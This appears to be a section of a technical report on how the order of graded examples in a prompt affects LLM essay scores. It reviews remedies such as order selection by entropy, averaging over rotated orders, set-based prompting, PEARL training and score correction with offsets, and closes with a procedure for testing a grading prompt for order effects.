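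| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 69% | 73% | 49% |
| Contextual calibration | 60% | 60% | 48% |
| Domain-conditional PMI | 67% | 73% | 50% |
| DEmO | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| Adjusted example representations | 76% | 75% | 53% |

Llama gave about 27 fewer right answers with contextual calibration, a drop that Saglam and Kalogerias attribute to overcorrection. Domain-conditional PMI also removes the model's prior preference for a label. They describe DEmO as a method that processes each example separately and combines the effects. The last row is their own method, which slightly changes the numbers that represent the examples inside the model until the model is more confident of the examples' labels. It took up to about a minute per question. The trial did not shuffle the examples, so its results don't show whether any of these methods reduces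 order effects.

*Enhancing In-Context Learning via Implicit Demonstration Augmentation* (2024) included a shuffling test of a method that adjusts the model's output as if the prompt contained many slightly different copies of each example. Accuracy varied less than with an ordinary prompt across ten sets of twelve film reviews, each in ten orders. The models were from the GPT-2 era, so the result is weak evidence about current graders.

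### Choosing an order

Lu and colleagues looked for good orders without using any more labelled texts. Their method relies on their finding that bad orders tend to produce the same label for nearly every text:

1. The model reads the examples in each possible order and writes new texts in the same style. The researchers pool these texts and discard the labels that the model wrote for them.
2. The model labels all the pooled texts with each order in turn.
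3. The researchers calculate how evenly each order spreads its labels and keep the four most even orders.

The measure of evenness is entropy, which they call GlobalE:

$$\text{GlobalE} = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of texts that get label $v$. An order that gives 90 of 100 texts the label "negative" scores 0.33, and one that gives 50 texts each label scores 0.69. A second measure, LocalE, applies the formula to the model's probabilities for each text and averages the results. It favours orders that leave the model less certain, on the theory that a model that is always certain is probably biased.

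Across all tasks and models, GlobalE raised accuracy by an average of 13% and LocalE by 9.6%. These are relative gains, so a 13% gain would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 68%. The table shows accuracy on the film reviews with five ordered labels, the task most like grading.

| Model (parameters) | Average order | Chosen by GlobalE | Chosen by LocalE | Best four in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
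| GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | 29.0% | 35.8% | 34.4% | 38.2% |
| GPT-2 (0.3 billion) | 25.9% | 31.7% | 31.0% | 40.5% |
| GPT-2 (0.8 billion) | 34.7% | 46.9% | 40.3% | 48.4% |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 41.7% | 43.5% | 45.1% | 50.9% |
| GPT-3 (2.7 billion) | 35.3% | 43.2% | 42.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 54.4% | 53.2% | 56.0% | 58.2% |

For the largest model, the orders that GlobalE chose were slightly worse than average. GlobalE also has a drawback when used for grading, because real grades are rarely spread evenly. If most essays in a class deserve a 3, GlobalE would still give a higher score to an order that produced as many 1s and 5s as 3s. A model that graded at random would get close to the top GlobalE score.

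A poster, *In context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions*, proposes two alternatives. One is to choose the order for which an empty input gives the most even probabilities, which turns contextual calibration into a selection rule and has the same problem with blank essays. The other is to run the orders on unlabelled texts and choose the one whose predicted labels best match a known distribution. It measures the mismatch as

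$$D = \sum_g \hat P(g)\, \ln \frac{\hat P(g)}{Q(g)}$$

where $\hat P(g)$ is the average probability that the model gives grade $g$ and $Q(g)$ is the expected share of that grade. An exam board could use last year's results as $Q$. A match would not show that the right essays got the right grades, however, and it could hide a real change in the quality of the essays.

Someone with enough human-graded essays can test different orders on them and choose the most accurate. Li and colleagues tried 128 random orders on 1,000 labelled items, then tested the most accurate one on 500 others. In classification, choosing from 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order in hindsight. With free-form answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, it took 64 to 100 orders to reach over 95%. Using more than about 250 labelled items brought little further benefit.

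Those percentages are less impressive than they sound, because an ordinary order may also come close to the best one. If the average order gets 75% right and the best gets 80%, a randomly chosen order reaches, on average, 94% of the best order's accuracy. A difference of a few points can still matter. The accuracy of GPT-5 nano, the only commercial model in the study, had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across orders and 2.0 across sets of examples.

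Three graded essays have only six orders, so testing all of them on 250 essays takes 1,500 gradings. The main risk is overfitting, or choosing an order that suits the test essays by luck. If every order truly matches the human grade on 60% of essays, and a grader tests each order on a different 100 essays, the best of the six results will be about 66% on average. Using the same essays for every order reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so the final estimate of accuracy should come from essays that weren't used to choose the order.

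An order that has a real advantage on one dataset or model may lose it on another. Li and colleagues found that the best order for one mathematics dataset did no better than a random order on another. Good orders also failed to carry over between the models Lu and colleagues tested, and whether it was better to end on a high or a low grade differed between the versions of GPT-3.5 that Yoshida tested. Anyone who chooses an order this way needs to choose again after each model update.

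### Averaging over several orders

Another approach is to run several orders and combine the results. Lupo, Magnusson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs*, tested this on descriptions of fathers in Swedish policy documents. A version of GPT-3 assigned 350 sentences to six categories after reading 15 labelled examples in three random orders. The researchers measured its agreement with three human coders using kappa, which, like QWK, corrects for chance but treats all disagreements as equally serious.

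| Order | Average kappa with human coders |
|---|---|
| First random order | 0.494 |
| Second random order | 0.483 |
| Third random order | 0.466 |
| Average of the three | 0.480 |
| Majority vote | 0.484 |

Voting beat the average order by 0.004 but cost three times as much. One pass through all 1,910 sentences cost $93, so three would have cost about $280. Lupo and colleagues advise choosing the best order on labelled texts where possible and voting otherwise. But they compared the best order with voting on the same 350 sentences they had used to choose it, so the best order's lead could be due to luck. They describe the effect of order in this experiment as not significant, so voting had little to correct.

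Later results also suggest modest gains from averaging over 16 orders (Chlon and colleagues) and from voting over nine batch orders (Xie and Alanwar).

It helps to separate what averaging can remove from what it can't. Suppose an essay's score is

$$y = t + m + r_g + \varepsilon$$

where $t$ is the score it deserves, $m$ is the bias from the model and the set of examples, $r_g$ is the pull of the last example when its grade is $g$, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that varies between runs. Averaging over $k$ random orders divides the standard deviation of the varying part by about $\sqrt{k}$. It leaves $m$ untouched, because the same examples are in every prompt.

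Random orders can also put the same grade last several times. Rotating the examples avoids this, because moving the first example to the end each time puts every example in every place once. The hypothetical grader that gives each example half the weight of the next shows the effect:

| Order of the scores | Last score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 5 | 5 | 3.57 |
| 1, 5, 3 | 3 | 3.29 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 1 | 2.14 |
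| Average | | 3.00 |

Averaging the scores across rotations gives 3, the same as if all three examples had equal weight, and takes three runs rather than the six needed to test all possible orders. With eight examples, rotation takes 8 runs instead of 40,320. But if the example scores are 5, 5 and 3, the rotated average is 4.33, because most of the examples have high scores and reordering them doesn't change that. A 5 also comes last in two of the three rotations, so balancing the grades as well as the examples requires averaging the two runs that end on a 5 before combining the result with the run that ends on a 3.

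Rotating which example comes last doesn't guarantee that the order effects cancel. Yoshida's results imply that, in the January version of GPT-3.5, ending on a high example instead of a medium one raised scores by 0.10 points, while ending on a low one lowered them by 0.28. Averaging the scores from all three endings would therefore give a result 0.06 points below the scores from prompts that end on a medium example, since (0.10 + 0 − 0.28)/3 = −0.06. Rotation would remove most of the effect in this case, as the gap between high and low endings is 0.38 points, but no published trial has tested it on essay scores.

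### Making the model ignore the order

The methods described so far leave the model itself sensitive to order. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues proved in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) that changing how a transformer processes its prompt can remove this sensitivity completely. Their method, set-based prompting, treats chosen parts of the prompt as parallel blocks. Tokens in one block cannot attend to tokens in another, and the position numbers restart in each block.

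Their own illustration uses the phrase "the aptly quick light reddy brown fox", with "aptly quick" as one block and "light reddy brown" as the other:

| Word | Usual position | New position | Earlier words it can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 1 | None |
| aptly | 2 | 2 | the |
| quick | 3 | 3 | the, aptly |
| light | 4 | 2 | the |
| reddy | 5 | 3 | the, light |
| brown | 6 | 4 | the, light, reddy |
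| fox | 7 | 5 | All of them |

In a grading prompt, the rubric would take the place of "the", each graded example would be a block, and the new essay would take the place of "fox". The changed mask is

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \le i \text{ and } (b_i = b_j \text{ or } b_i = \varnothing \text{ or } b_j = \varnothing) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the new position numbers, $b_i$ is the block that contains token $i$, and $\varnothing$ means that the token is outside all blocks. Token $i$ can read token $j$ only when $M_{ij}$ is 1.

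The output of attention is a weighted sum of the information from every token that the current one can attend to, and the weights depend on the tokens' content and positions. Swapping two blocks changes neither the content nor the positions, and the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so the attention output stays the same. This holds in every layer, so the model's output also stays the same.

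This guarantee can reduce accuracy because the model has less information when it processes each example separately, and because its training never included several tokens with the same position number. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions with the answer options as parallel blocks. Accuracy usually stayed within the range produced by reordering the options in an ordinary prompt. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) reduced the loss of accuracy by training models further on prompts in the new format. Training that widened the margin between right and wrong answers worked better than the standard method. Both studies tested the order of answer options, so neither shows what happens when the blocks are graded essays.

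The guarantee covers order but not length, which could cause a new problem with graded essays. In the table, "brown" has position 4 and "quick" has position 3, so the end of the longer block is closer to "fox". In a grading prompt, the score of the longest example would be closest to the new essay. If closeness causes recency bias, the model could favour that example's grade in every order. That grade may often be high, because longer essays tend to get better grades. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* reports a correlation of 0.71 between length and human scores in one large collection. Using examples of similar length would reduce the risk.

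Some researchers have changed only the position signals. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (2023) calls a model invariant if it gives the same prediction for every order of the examples. The study tested small transformers that learned simple mathematical functions, with identical position codes for each example. These models came closer to invariance than ordinary ones and performed better when the test data differed from the training data. Chlon and colleagues made a similar change to Qwen and removed most of its order effect, but the causal mask can still reveal the order.

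Training can also reduce order effects without changing the mask or positions. *PEARL* (2025) trains a model on the orders that it handles worst. A second network searches for a damaging order, and the model's weights then change to improve its answer for that order. In symbols, training aims for

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi}\; L(\theta, \pi)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\pi$ for an order of the examples and $L$ for the error. Training on random orders would minimise the average error instead, which can leave a few very bad orders. PEARL improved both average and worst-case performance. As the prompts grew from three examples to five, the average gain levelled off while the worst-case gain rose from 65.5% to 73.6%.

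PEARL makes bad orders less damaging but does not guarantee the same answer for every order. Like set-based prompting, it also requires control over the model, so most people who grade through a commercial service cannot use it.

### Correcting the finished scores

Score correction treats the model as a marker who may be too harsh or too lenient. The grader has the model score some essays that people have already graded, measures the difference and adjusts all later scores. With a constant offset, the correction is

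$$y' = y - (\bar m - \bar h)$$

where $\bar m$ and $\bar h$ are the model's and the humans' average scores for the graded essays. A linear correction also adjusts the spread:

$$y' = \bar h + \frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_m}\,(y - \bar m)$$

where $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard deviations of the human and model scores.

*LLM Judges as Raters* tested these corrections on 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's school-leaving exam, marked out of 1,000. The table shows the root-mean-square error, averaged over 12 models, on essays not used in the correction. This measure gives large errors extra weight.

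| Correction | Human-graded essays used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Constant offset | 10 | 167 |
| Constant offset | 30 | 162 |
| Constant offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays provided most of the benefit, and going from 30 to 100 made little difference. The equipercentile method overfitted. It matches each model score to the human score with the same rank, so it has many more values to estimate. Even the best correction left an error of 154, because no general adjustment can fix a model's disagreement with humans about particular essays.

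Without correction, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1% at a pass mark of 600. Correcting its scores by a constant offset calculated from 100 essays reduced wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes to 16%. The remaining errors were still serious, as about a quarter of the essays got the wrong result, compared with more than half before.

A constant offset fully corrects a bias only if the bias is the same for every essay. The pull of the last example probably varies, because a score that already equals that example's grade can't move closer to it. If a final example graded 1 pulled every score a fifth of the way towards 1, roughly the strength of the effect in Yoshida's most sensitive model, a score of 4 would fall by 0.6 and a score of 2 by 0.2.

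| Score without the pull | Score with the pull | After adding 0.4 | After a linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The constant offset corrects the average but leaves scores too high for weak essays and too low for strong ones. The linear correction reverses the pull exactly in this case, though rounding to whole grades would leave some error. Neither correction would work if the last example changed from essay to essay, so one advantage of a fixed set of examples, like the one in the Austrian study, is that it makes these corrections possible.

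Models can also compress the scale without any graded examples. In the Portuguese essays, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Some of this apparent compression comes from error in the human scores, because the lowest-scored essays include some that the human marked too harshly. The researcher therefore repeated the analysis on four sets of English essays, using one rater's scores to sort the essays and another's to measure the error. Compression was clear in two sets, absent in one and reversed in the last, so a grader needs to check for compression before choosing a linear correction.

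*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* recommends correcting scores but does not test a correction. It measures how many human-graded essays it takes to detect a bias, starting with five and adding five at a time until a 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The median was 5 to 10 essays in the study's three datasets, but the maximum was 1,460. Five essays were enough to detect a strong bias, such as Llama 3.1 70B scoring grammar a full point too low. Detecting the same model's bias of −0.05 on overall scores took hundreds.

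Detecting a bias takes fewer essays than measuring it precisely. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, an offset estimated from five essays has a standard error of 0.31, compared with 0.13 from 30 essays and 0.07 from 100. Each quality also needs its own offset. With a short prompt, the same Llama model scored cohesion 0.12 points too low but spelling and punctuation conventions 1.05 points too low.

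The human-graded essays should go through the same prompt as the new ones, with the examples in the same order, and should not include the examples. A correction calculated with one order would carry that order's bias into scores produced with another. Model updates also shift scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, updating from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points out of 1,000, which would look like a sudden drop in the quality of students' writing. A separate correction for each version removed the drop on average. Rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study, but detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, took about 100.

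More elaborate corrections use several groups of judgments at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the confidence of models that choose the better of two answers. If a judge is 80% confident in the answers it sees first but humans prefer only 65% of them, its confidence is too high for that group. The method corrects such gaps across position, length and model family, as well as patterns not specified in advance. On five benchmarks, it reduced these biases and improved the judges' predictions. A grader who rotates examples could try the same idea by grouping scores by the last example's grade, though the study did not test numerical scores.

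### An order test for a grading prompt

Before choosing a remedy, a grader can find out whether the prompt has an order effect at all. The test needs about 100 new essays, which don't need human grades:

1. Choose three graded examples with different scores, such as 1, 3 and 5. Keep the rest of the prompt, the model version and the settings fixed.
2. Score all the new essays with the examples in the orders 3, 1, 5; then 1, 5, 3; then 5, 3, 1. Each score comes last once.
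3. Run one of these orders twice more without changing anything.
4. Compare the average scores, and count how many essays change grade between different orders and between the repeat runs.

This takes five runs, or 500 gradings. Invented results for 100 essays might look like this:

| Comparison | Difference in average score | Essays whose grade changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 last instead of 1 last | +0.34 | 38 |
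| 5 last instead of 3 last | +0.12 | 16 |
| 3 last instead of 1 last | +0.22 | 26 |
| Repeat runs of one order, average of three pairs | 0.01 | 6 |

Ordinary variation changes about 6 grades, so the order causes most of the 38 changes in the first row. If 36 of the 38 essays went up by a point and 2 went down, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average score is about 0.24 to 0.44. The average also rises with the score of the last example, as expected under recency bias.

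If instead 38 grades changed but half went up and half went down by the same amount, the average would stay the same. Correcting the average would not help, but averaging each grade over several orders could make individual grades more consistent. If the average fell when the example graded 5 came last, that would be a contrast effect, which the same rotation could balance.

The three orders don't fully separate the effect of the last example from that of the one before it, because a final 5 always follows a 1 and a final 1 always follows a 3. Running the other three orders as well means that, for each final score, the other two scores appear in both orders. Repeating the test with different essays that have the same scores shows whether the grade or one unusual essay causes the effect.
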